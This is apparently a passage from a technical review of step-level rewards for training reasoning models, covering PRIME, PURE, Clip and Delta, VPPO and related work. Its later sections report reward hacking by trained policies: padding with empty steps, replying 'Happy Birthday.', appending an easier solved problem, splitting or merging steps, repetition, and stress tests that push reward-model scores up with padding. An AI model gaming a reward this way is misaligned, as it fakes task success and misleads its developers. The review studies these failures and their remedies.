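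| Qwen3-14B | 75.9% | 77.6% | 8,325 | 4,324 |

Ordinary GRPO brought the largest model to 77.4% with 6,975 tokens, so the step rewards mainly shortened that model's output. On the smallest model, step credit without an outcome reward lowered accuracy to 40.9%. Combining the two without a length penalty gave 45.7%. Adding a length penalty spread evenly over the steps gave 46.3% with 5,499 tokens, so aiming the penalty at unhelpful steps also did more to shorten the output than to raise accuracy.

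A deletion test supports the measure. The researchers removed one late step from correct solutions and had the model continue without it. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when the removed step had high credit, 5.5 points when it was chosen at random, and 1.3 points when it had low credit.

But SWAP applies step rewards only to solutions that end with the right answer. It still penalizes the three correct lines of Solution B as much as the wrong last line, and the model learns nothing from a group with no right answers. The method is therefore better suited to trimming successful reasoning than to learning from failures.

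### When confidence misleads

A rise in confidence doesn't show that a step is valid. Suppose a solver writes, "27 is odd, so n must be odd." The inference is wrong, since five pens and two notebooks cost 25, which is also odd. But it rules out half of the possible answers and leaves 3 among the rest, so the probability of 3 may rise and the step may earn credit. A lucky guess of 3 would earn even more. A useful equation can earn nothing if the model needs several more lines before it can use the equation.

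Some text is also probable regardless of the reasoning before it. *P2S* (2026) measures how much a step raises the probability of the rest of a reference solution, then subtracts the log-probability of the same text with the earlier steps masked. *Dr. Free* (2026), which trains a model to write search questions, credits the evidence for a question only if it makes the answer more probable than every tested shortcut does.

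A leaked answer can cause the largest rise. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments returned the reference to the model in some form, often through feedback text or error messages. If a tool's reply contains the answer, the step that called the tool could get nearly all the credit. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) penalizes sharp jumps in the answer's predictability as a sign of leakage. This makes sense for its task of rewriting a question before another model solves it. In a reasoning chain, however, a sharp jump may not indicate leakage, because the last step of a sound derivation is supposed to make the answer obvious.

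Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, measure the gain after every token, so they need no step boundaries. By Bayes' rule, a token's gain equals

log [p(token | text so far, answer) / p(token | text so far)],

which is how much more likely the token becomes once the model knows the answer. They also used this ratio to choose tokens at test time, when the answer is unknown. Their prompt told the model that it had the answer but left the space for it blank. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 40.8% to 56.7%.

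They describe the measure as "remarkably robust" to the answer in the prompt, which could even be random. The ratio may therefore favour text that resembles a worked explanation, whether or not it leads to the given answer. This concern applies less directly to their training reward, which uses the real answer.

Another weakness of that reward is that a model could increase its gains by becoming less confident beforehand. Liu and colleagues treat the earlier probability as fixed when computing the gradient, so training doesn't push it down.

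The reward's scale matters when the answer starts out very unlikely. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward equal to the answer's probability provides no learning signal when that probability is almost zero. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as much as a rise from one in a thousand to certainty.

### Token rewards from a solution-level score

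A reward model that learns only whether whole solutions are right can also produce a score for every token, if its score has a particular form. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a solution y as

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here π_φ is the language model being trained, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β sets the scale. Training raises r for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones.

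A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

r(y) = Σₜ β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)].

Each term is the reward for one token, and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens. Suppose β is 1 and the ratios of the two models' probabilities for the lines of Solution B are 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1. The line rewards are then 0.41, 0.18, 0.10 and −2.30, which add up to −1.62, the score of the whole solution.

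The partial sum qₜ, which covers the first t tokens, also acts as a kind of value. The ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y) equals e^(r(y)/β). Take its average over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. The reference model's probabilities for the endings cancel, and those of π_φ add up to 1, which leaves the ratio for the first t tokens. Therefore

qₜ = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)].

This average gives extra weight to endings with high scores. It approaches the plain average over endings when β is very large and the best ending's score when β is very small. These two extremes resemble Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels.

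The formula holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It shows that the token rewards are consistent with the reward model's final scores, but not that those scores are accurate or that the token rewards penalize the right line.

Yuan and colleagues trained such models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. The models were better at choosing among complete solutions than the team's own version of Math-Shepherd, which needed about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the models further, but those labels contain many errors, so accurate human labels might still help.

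### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these token rewards to train a policy. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one model, which become the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference. It then repeats the following loop:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program grades them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it computes the share of tests passed.
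3. The program drops problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
4. The reward model and the reference model read the remaining solutions, and the ratio of their probabilities gives a reward for every token.
5. The reward model trains on the same solutions and grades.
6. The program adds up the token rewards from each token onward and combines the sum with the outcome reward. Both parts include a comparison with the other solutions to the same problem.
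7. The policy trains on the resulting advantages.

At the start, the reward model and the reference model are identical, so every token reward is zero. The rewards become informative only as the reward model learns from the policy's attempts.

Step 5 matters because a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. When Cui and colleagues froze the reward model, its accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones started high and then fell, but when they kept updating it, accuracy rose. A reward model given extra training on 500,000 solutions from other models did worse than one that began as a copy of the policy, perhaps because the copy learned only from text like the policy's own.

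The main experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that already had some imitation training. PRIME matched the final training reward of a run with only outcome rewards in 40% as many updates, and it finished with a training reward 6.9% higher. Both runs generated the same number of solutions per update, so PRIME also needed fewer solutions to catch up, but it has to run and train an extra model.

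The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 updates. RLOO compares each solution with the average of the others in its group. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

PRIME raised accuracy with every algorithm, by between 1.7 and 4.1 points, but it is less clear that better credit for individual tokens explains the gains. With no discounting, the rewards from token t onward add up to r(y) − qₜ₋₁, the score of the whole solution minus the partial sum through token t−1. In another run, Cui and colleagues kept −qₜ₋₁ as a baseline but left out r(y). Average accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 37.8% for REINFORCE with PRIME. In their formulas, these two runs differ only by one number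 per solution, so some of the benefit may come from adding a graded score for the whole solution.

Giving each step the sum of its own reward and all later ones, as the step-reward version of GRPO does, also penalizes earlier steps for later mistakes. Before any comparison with other solutions, the four lines of Solution B would get −1.62, −2.03, −2.21 and −2.30.

PRIME needs gradable answers throughout training, because both the policy and the reward model learn from the grades. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) says that PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes, though PRIME's coding reward is a fraction. In mathematics, PRIME also can't help with problems the policy never solves, because the filter removes them.

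When Cui and colleagues skipped the imitation training, the model improved faster at first but levelled off after about 50 updates. They suspect its solutions had become too similar.

### Blaming the weakest step

Fitting only the sum of the token rewards does not identify which step is wrong. *FreePRM* (2025) more crudely labels every step with the final result, so all four lines of Solution B count as wrong. To reduce the effect of wrong labels, its model can assign some probability to a third "buffer" class when a label appears unreliable.

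Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, published in June, train a model to find the error itself. They assume that a solution is right only if every step is right. Their model reads the solution from the beginning to the end of each step and gives a probability pₜ that the text so far contains an error. The whole solution is then a bag of partial solutions with a single label, right or wrong. To compare its predictions with that label, the program combines them into one number:

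p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/α).

The weights are larger for the partial solutions that look most faulty, and the temperature α controls how much larger. Suppose the model's error probabilities for Solution B are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Temperature | Weights of the four lines | Combined probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.21, 0.42 | 0.45 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.94 | 0.85 |

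Because Solution B is wrong, training raises the error probabilities of its steps, mostly that of the last line. The opening step, p + n = 7, also appears in correct solutions, where training lowers its error probability. Over many examples, high error probabilities should end up on steps that rarely occur in correct solutions.

Taking the highest probability would fit the assumption more directly, but it failed in an early experiment. The last partial solution is the whole solution, so the model learned to judge the solution only at that point and gave nearly zero probability to errors at earlier steps. With the softer weights, every step affects training.

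In one example, the third of four steps in a solution to a seating problem multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The model's error probabilities for the four steps are 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99.

The table shows average F1 scores on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error.

| Training method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
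| Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| Implicit token rewards | 30.9% | 32.5% |
| Weakest link | 37.6% | 40.2% |

These are clear gains over the other two methods, but the Qwen team's model of similar size scored 56.5% when trained on human labels. Jia and colleagues also chose the temperature using human step labels from one part of ProcessBench, so the result still depends partly on step labels.

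In a separate experiment, the researchers used human-labelled solutions but kept only a label for whether each solution contained an error. This raised the score to 64.3%, close to that of a model trained on all the step labels. But the experiment used a different base model, and people had still checked the steps. Final answers provide weaker evidence, because a flawed solution can end with the right answer. When the researchers replaced 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones labelled "right", the score fell to 62.0%.

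With a small enough temperature, the true step labels provably minimise the expected loss. The proof assumes that a sound partial solution doesn't occur overwhelmingly in wrong solutions. If the model never solves a problem, even the sound openings occur only in wrong solutions, so the method has to generalise from easier problems.

Self-correction also breaks the weakest-link assumption, since a chain can include an error, fix it and reach the right answer. Jia and colleagues suggest removing withdrawn steps before scoring, but they didn't test this. They also didn't use their model in reinforcement learning.

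### Tying each step to final success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, published in September of that year, describe a related method, conditional reward modeling, and do test it in reinforcement learning. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the solution go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the whole solution is right is then the product of the terms 1 − h(t). The reward for a step is

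rₜ = log(1 − h(t)),

so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance of success. If h is 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80 for the lines of Solution B, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11, −0.05 and −1.61. The estimated chance of success is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16. No reward can be above zero, so a model can't increase its total by adding steps.

Zhang and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the chance of success as the potential. But the potential isn't zero at the end, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. The policy maximises the reward model's estimate of success, which is a good goal only if the estimate is accurate.

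Final answers alone aren't enough to train the model, because they determine only the product of the step probabilities, and many combinations of steps give the same product. The model therefore also learns the position of the first error in wrong solutions from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. On 500 MATH problems, it chose a right answer from 128 solutions 56.6% of the time with these labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 38.2% with none. A majority vote was right 44.8% of the time.

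The reinforcement learning results are nevertheless strong. The table gives each policy's average score across six mathematics benchmarks. All the policies started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The PURE method judges a solution by its lowest step score.

| Reward | Without answer checking | With answer checking |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | – | 43.7% |
| PRIME | – | 44.5% |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward modeling | 48.5% | 49.7% |

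Conditional reward modeling beat the outcome reward even without checking answers during policy training. However, part of its lead comes from AIME 2024, where the policy trained with it solved 13 of 30 problems and the outcome-trained policy solved 9. Adding answer checking lowered the 13 to 10, which suggests that differences of this size can be noise.

### The design work that remains

These methods don't require the developer to list expected equations or write a rubric for each problem. They can also credit an unexpected route, such as solving the pens problem from the price difference. But each method still needs information about the outcome, and the developer still has to make several design choices.

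| Method | Needed for training | Choices that remain |
|---|---|---|
| SWAP | A reference answer for each problem | Step size, length target and weight of step credit |
| PRIME | An answer checker or tests for each problem | Reward scale, difficulty filter and weight of each reward |
| Weakest link | Solutions marked right or wrong | Step boundaries and temperature |
| Conditional reward modeling | Solutions marked right or wrong, with first-error labels for the reward model | Step boundaries and how to combine it with an outcome reward |

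PRIME scores tokens, so it doesn't need step boundaries, but SWAP's accuracy depends on how the reasoning is split. With chunks of about 350 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on 500 MATH problems. Splitting at sentences lowered this to 79.3%, probably because short fragments made the gains less reliable. On AIME 2024, increasing the chunks to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.0%.

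Choosing a reference answer can also require new design work outside mathematics. Many different programs can solve the same coding task, so there is no single text whose probability SWAP can measure. It instead uses substitutes such as the expected output or a function's signature, the line that names the function and its inputs. SWAP does not cover open-ended tasks without a clear target answer. Proofs pose a different problem, because a model can give the stated conclusion a high probability before it has proved anything.

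## Combining step scores, and how models exploit them

A process reward model scores each step, and the training program must turn those scores into rewards. If it combines them badly, even a reward model that is good at choosing between finished solutions can sharply lower a policy's accuracy. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model. Training it with PPO on an outcome reward raised its accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added a process reward model's scores to the outcome reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems.

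### Adding up the scores

The reward was 5 for a right answer plus a score between 0 and 1 for every step. Six empty steps that score 0.9 each therefore earn more than the 5 points for a right answer. The policy quickly learned to write longer and longer solutions. In one attempt at a question about a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Later steps were single words or an emoji. Even the step "nothing" earned 0.13, and the whole attempt earned 146.

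The reward model was trained on rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's. A line like "Solve" doesn't stop a completion from succeeding, so a high score for it isn't exactly a mistake. The problem arises because each new line earns that score again.

Simple corrections for length did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and padded it with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, all three padded versions still earned more reward than the original. Dividing the scores by the number of steps still favoured repeating the last sentence. Normalising the scores across a group of solutions, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the problems to 12.4% after five.

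### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the scores. Let sₖ be the reward model's score after step k of a solution with K steps.

**Clip** subtracts a threshold η and removes anything above zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0).

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses reward. Padding can then never raise the total.

**Delta** pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

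rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, with r_(K−1) = s_(K−1) and r_K = 0.

The last step gets no score because the outcome reward already covers it. From step k onward, the rewards add up to

(sₖ − sₖ₊₁) + (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ₊₂) + … + s_(K−1) = sₖ.

Each step's credit is therefore its own score times a weight α, plus the outcome reward. The scores of later steps cancel, so extra steps can't add to the credit of earlier ones.

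The table applies these rules to Solution C of the pens problem, which swaps the prices in its second line. The scores are invented, η is 0.8 and α is 1. Each of the last four columns shows the credit a line receives when the algorithm sums all rewards from that line onward. The answer is wrong, so the outcome reward adds nothing.

| Line | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
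| p + n = 7 | 0.95 | 1.30 | −2.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5p + 3n = 27 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −2.05 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 35 − 2n = 27 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.45 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| n = 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Clip alone penalizes the correct first line for low-scoring lines that come after it. Delta alone fixes that, but it still gives a higher reward to a restatement that scores 0.98 than to a useful equation that scores 0.94. Applying Clip first removes this difference because both lines score above the threshold.

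The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply to Delta. The intermediate terms cancel in both, but Delta subtracts in the opposite order. Shaping only subtracts a baseline from each step's credit, whereas Delta adds the score *after* the step, which depends on what the policy chose.

Delta subtracts each step's score from the reward of the step before it. If the algorithm counted this subtraction against the step that caused it, the subtraction would cancel that step's own score, and only the first step's score would matter. PPO avoids this because it judges each step only by the rewards from that step onward.

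| Reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Outcome reward | 30.6% |
| With an outcome reward model added | 30.6% |
| With plain step scores added | 11.2% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta together prevent the collapse. Their main benefit is that they make a process reward model safe to add, since the gain over the outcome reward is less than one percentage point. Results on five other models were similar. When the models always chose their most likely next token, the step scores helped five of the six models, by at most 0.9 points, and slightly hurt the other. With random sampling, they helped all six by between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

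### Judging a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that models exploit step scores because training adds them up. When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each one by its lowest step score. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the scores, so the policy is trained towards a different target from the one on which the reward model did well. The paper's method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

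Here is Solution C again, with a line of planning at the start. The scores are again invented, and this reward model can give negative scores.

| Line | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll write one equation for the items and one for the cost." | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| p + n = 7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 5p + 3n = 27 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 35 − 2n = 27 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
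| n = 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives the planning line the most credit. Ten more lines like it would raise the sum by 9 but leave the lowest score unchanged. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real nine-step attempt. The sum gave the three planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative credit. Policies trained this way learned to plan without calculating. One answered a trigonometry question with a seven-step outline that never produced a number.

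PURE needs little new code, because it only rescales the scores before an ordinary algorithm adds them up. Each score is multiplied by a weight

wᵢ = e^(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−sⱼ/T),

with T = 0.1 in the main experiments. In the example, the swapped equation gets about 95% of the weight, so the sum is close to the lowest score.

PURE gains stability but loses some of the detail in the step scores. Correct lines before a mistake lose credit, much as they do under an outcome reward.

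### Training with sums, minima and a few answers

Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on the human labels in PRM800K and used it on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when the program also checked some final answers. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the starting model's 39.5%.

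When the reward was the lowest step score and answers were not checked, training went well for more than 200 training steps. At step 270, the reward model's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The same failure occurred in every run that relied on the reward model alone. In the table above, a reply consisting only of the planning line would have a lowest score of 0.9, far higher than that of a full attempt with one mistake. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening does not depend on whether anything follows.

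Adding an outcome reward for a tenth of the problems, about 800, kept training stable. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. "Both" means lowest step scores for all problems, plus checked answers for that tenth.

| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | Lowest step score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
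| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, the paper lists an average of 49.3%, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3%.)

The 5-point lead in the middle row is weaker than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a test with 40 problems. The combined method scored 82.5% on it and answer-only training scored 60%, a gap of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 0.6 points. The other two models' leads depend less on AMC23, which contributed 1 point of one model's 3.8-point lead and none of the other's 2.7-point lead. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates the results for every method.

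The evidence for faster learning is better. On 500 MATH problems, the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as the answer-only run to reach the same accuracy. That figure doesn't include the human labeling or the compute used to run the reward model.

Training can still collapse when the reward includes a check of the final answer. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at step 365. From step 361, some very long and repetitive solutions had reached the right answer, and the answer checker gave them full marks. The policy learned to repeat itself in about five updates. Withholding the answer reward from these solutions helped little, because the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

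### Which design choices invite which exploits

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) report further exploits, most of which follow directly from the reward formula.

| Design choice | What the policy learned to write | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the step scores | Empty steps, or plans without calculations | Clip and Delta, or the lowest score |
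| Pay for the share of steps that are correct | Many tiny steps | A step penalty |
| Subtract an average once per step | The whole solution as one step | An average per token, or a step penalty |
| Grade the whole text in any format | A second, easier problem with its solution | One answer, with nothing after it |
| Pay for every true sentence | True sentences that add nothing | A penalty for repeating earlier sentences |
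| Use the lowest score without checking answers | Irrelevant or empty replies | Checked answers for some problems |

**Splitting steps.** Rahman and colleagues used a reward model that writes out its judgement of each step and then a final verdict on the solution. In one version of the reward, a solution with k correct steps out of n earned

0.4 · (k/n) + 0.6 · y,

where y is 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise. Solution B of the pens problem has three correct lines out of four, so it earns 0.30. If the policy splits those three lines into nine, the share rises to nine out of ten, and the same failed solution earns 0.36. In training, a problem that the policy had solved in 19 steps took 39 steps later on, with simple additions spread over several lines. This version did worst of the four they tried.

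**Merging steps.** A different formula had the opposite effect: the policy put everything into a single step. The formula gave each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps, so that a fully correct solution earned 1. It then subtracted the average step reward μ from each step before adding them up. The first step of a correct solution therefore gets credit proportional to 1 − Kμ. If μ is 0.2, this value is 0.2 for a solution in four steps and 0.8 for the same solution in one.

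Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average for each step. Their program split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In their example, the policy calculated the length of a line in a triangle in one unbroken block and got it wrong. A process reward model can't identify which part of a solution is wrong when the whole solution is a single step.

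**Appending a solved problem.** When Rahman and colleagues trained without format rules, the policy attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model scored the second problem and gave the maximum reward. With the two reward models that judge reasoning steps, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy dropped to almost zero. A reward model that gave only a final verdict lasted until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly. Rahman and colleagues fixed the problem by giving no reward unless the text had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it.

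With that rule in place, the final verdict alone was a good reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on checked answers. Several of these tests are small, but the lead also held on all six when each score was averaged over 16 attempts. The reward model had learned from majority votes over 16 automatic checks of each step, without human labels or known answers. So a process reward model can be useful even when training doesn't use its individual step scores.

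Nie and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about a given passage. When the answer was right, each sentence of the reasoning earned 1 if the passage supported it and −1 if it didn't. The models learned to write true sentences that didn't help answer the question.

The remedy compares each supported sentence with the most similar one before it. If the similarity is above 0.9, the sentence counts as redundant and loses 0.2 for the first repetition of that earlier sentence, 0.4 for the second and so on, though the penalty can't push its reward below zero. An irrelevant sentence can still avoid the penalty if it differs enough from earlier ones, because the program doesn't check whether it helps answer the question. The penalty had a modest effect. For the smallest DeepSeek model trained, removing it lowered the average answer score from 62.3 to 61.1 and the share of answers that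 the passage supported from 79.8% to 77.9%.

A reward designer can test for many of these exploits before training by taking one solution, splitting or merging its steps, padding it, or cutting it short, and checking whether the total score rises. This won't find every exploit, since some, like "Happy Birthday", are hard to think of in advance.

### Tests of public reward models

Two studies from 2026 tested process reward models that anyone can download. In *Reward Under Attack*, published in March, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, with a reward model's score as the only reward.

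| Reward model | Score before | Score after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | About 0.1 | Above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Not given | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

With the Qwen reward model, the policy ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The program scored each solution by its lowest step score, so this is the same empty-reply exploit as in PURE, with a different reward model.

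Trained with the Skywork reward model, the policy wrote long, elaborate solutions that were wrong. To measure how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained one after rephrasing. Rephrasing removed 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Ordinary solutions lose little when rephrased (0.02 on average with a larger Skywork model), so the policy does seem to have learned phrases that the reward model scores highly. Few answers were right, so the other 57% of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

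The policy in this test was weak and the problems were very hard, so an outcome reward would also have had few successes to learn from. The low accuracy is therefore less informative than the fact that the scores rose to near their maximum while accuracy stayed low.

Tiwari and colleagues also edited existing solutions and measured how the scores from the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. The table gives the average change. A good reward model's score should stay the same for the first edit and change sharply for the next two.

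| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen model usually detected false assumptions, while the Skywork model mostly missed them. Removing the question made little difference to either model's scores. That may be reasonable for a model that checks whether each line follows from the last, but it also helps explain why a reply can score well without addressing the question. In another test, an automated search found text that, when added to flawed solutions, raised the smallest Skywork model's scores for them above 0.9. The search had little success against the other two models.

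Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, published in August, looked at how the rule for combining scores affects the same Qwen model. They started from correct solutions and searched for edits that made the answer wrong and the score higher. Padding did most of the work. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average of ū changes the overall average by

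m(ū − r̄) / (k + m).

Any padding that scores above the current average therefore raises it. The lowest score can't rise when the edit only adds steps.

Suppose the four lines of Solution B score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10. The average is 0.70 and the lowest score is 0.10. Adding four lines of "Checking again confirms this", each scoring 0.95, raises the average to 0.825. With 17 such lines, the wrong solution overtakes a correct one that averages 0.90. The lowest score stays at 0.10.

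| Problems | Rule | Successful edits | Largest gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Average | 44 | 0.294 |
| GSM8K | Lowest score | 1 | Not given |
| MATH-500 | Average | 41 | 0.232 |
| MATH-500 | Lowest score | 19 | 0.020 |

These counts overstate the danger a little, because several edits can come from one solution and any increase in score, however small, counts as a success. When step scores were averaged, 16.8% of the GSM8K problems had at least one successful edit, but only 3.7% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. When the lowest step score was used, 19 edits still succeeded on MATH-500, but their gains were tiny. The weakness also depends on the model, since scores from a reward model by another group, RLHFlow, rose by at most 0.005 under either rule.

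In a control test, padding without any content worked just as well as padding that falsely claimed to have verified the answer. Shihab and Afrin had first thought that these false claims explained the higher scores. Wrong numbers or missing steps never raised the score without padding.

They then trained the Qwen model further on the successful edits and searched again. On 54 problems kept out of this training, the number with a successful edit fell from eight to between two and four. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, so the worst cases were still fairly bad. The repaired model was also tested mainly on the kind of padding it had been trained on, and no one trained a policy against it. An optimiser that is free to write anything would be harder to defend against than a search limited to five kinds of edit.

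### Trusting the reward model only to find the first error

A more cautious approach is to set a solution's total credit by its outcome and use the step scores only to choose which steps receive it. In the version Rahman and colleagues tried, only the steps judged correct get positive credit in a successful solution, and only the steps judged wrong get negative credit in a failed one. The three correct lines of Solution B then get zero instead of a penalty. This reward performed best of the four they tested, scoring 44.0% on three benchmarks against 41.1% for rewarding the outcome alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy wrote so many that the reward model no longer flagged the wrong ones.

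Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, published in January, narrow the reward model's job further. They point out that most scores have no clear right value, whereas "which step is the first wrong one?" does, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench already measure how well a model answers it. Their method, VPPO, works like this:

1. A program checks the final answer. A right answer earns 1, whatever the steps look like.
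2. If the answer is wrong, the reward model finds the first wrong step.
3. The steps before it, or an initial part of them, earn α = 0.5. Everything from there on earns 0.
4. The program averages these values over the tokens of each solution, takes the mean of those averages across the group, and subtracts it from every token's value.

The table applies this to the pens problem, assuming that all lines are equally long and that the reward model finds the errors correctly. The first group contains the four solutions from the start, including D, the lucky guess. The second contains only the two failures, B and C.

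| Part of the solution | GRPO, all four | VPPO, all four | GRPO, only B and C | VPPO, only B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | +1 | +0.375 | – | – |
| First three lines of B | −1 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Last line of B | −1 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First line of C | −1 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Other lines of C | −1 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |

Even when every attempt fails, VPPO encourages the good openings and discourages the mistakes. In the mixed group, the good openings still get a slightly negative advantage because the group average is higher than 0.5. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues recommend raising a good opening's negative advantage to zero.

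Failed attempts usually begin with correct work that can be reused. In 3,000 failed attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and those steps made up 34% of the solution on average. Liu and colleagues also took 30 AIME 2025 problems and restarted failed attempts from just before the first error. On eight problems where all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one restart succeeded. However, each problem could get up to 32 restarts from each of 32 openings, or 1,024 extra attempts, and the same number of fresh attempts might also have solved some of those eight problems.

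Nie and colleagues build such restarts into training. When a sentence isn't supported by the passage, their program cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the supported part, so the bad continuation can be compared directly with a new one. The restarts mattered much more than the penalty for redundant sentences. Without the restarts, the average answer score fell from 62.3 to 54.3.

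VPPO prevents the worst exploits by limiting a failed attempt's reward to at most 0.5 per token, so padding can't make it score higher than a right answer. Liu and colleagues report that VPPO beat both outcome-only training and earlier methods that used a process reward model, with one attempt per problem and with several.

The formula still has two weaknesses. In a group where every attempt fails, a restatement before the first error gets the same positive credit as a useful equation. And a reply like "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so if the reward model flags nothing, the reply could receive 0.5 and become the highest-scoring attempt in the group. VPPO also depends on reliably finding the first error, which is still difficult. On ProcessBench, PURE's reward model had an F1 score of 57.5%, and the best one from Rahman and colleagues had 67.5%. If the model flags an error too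 late, VPPO rewards the step that caused the failure.

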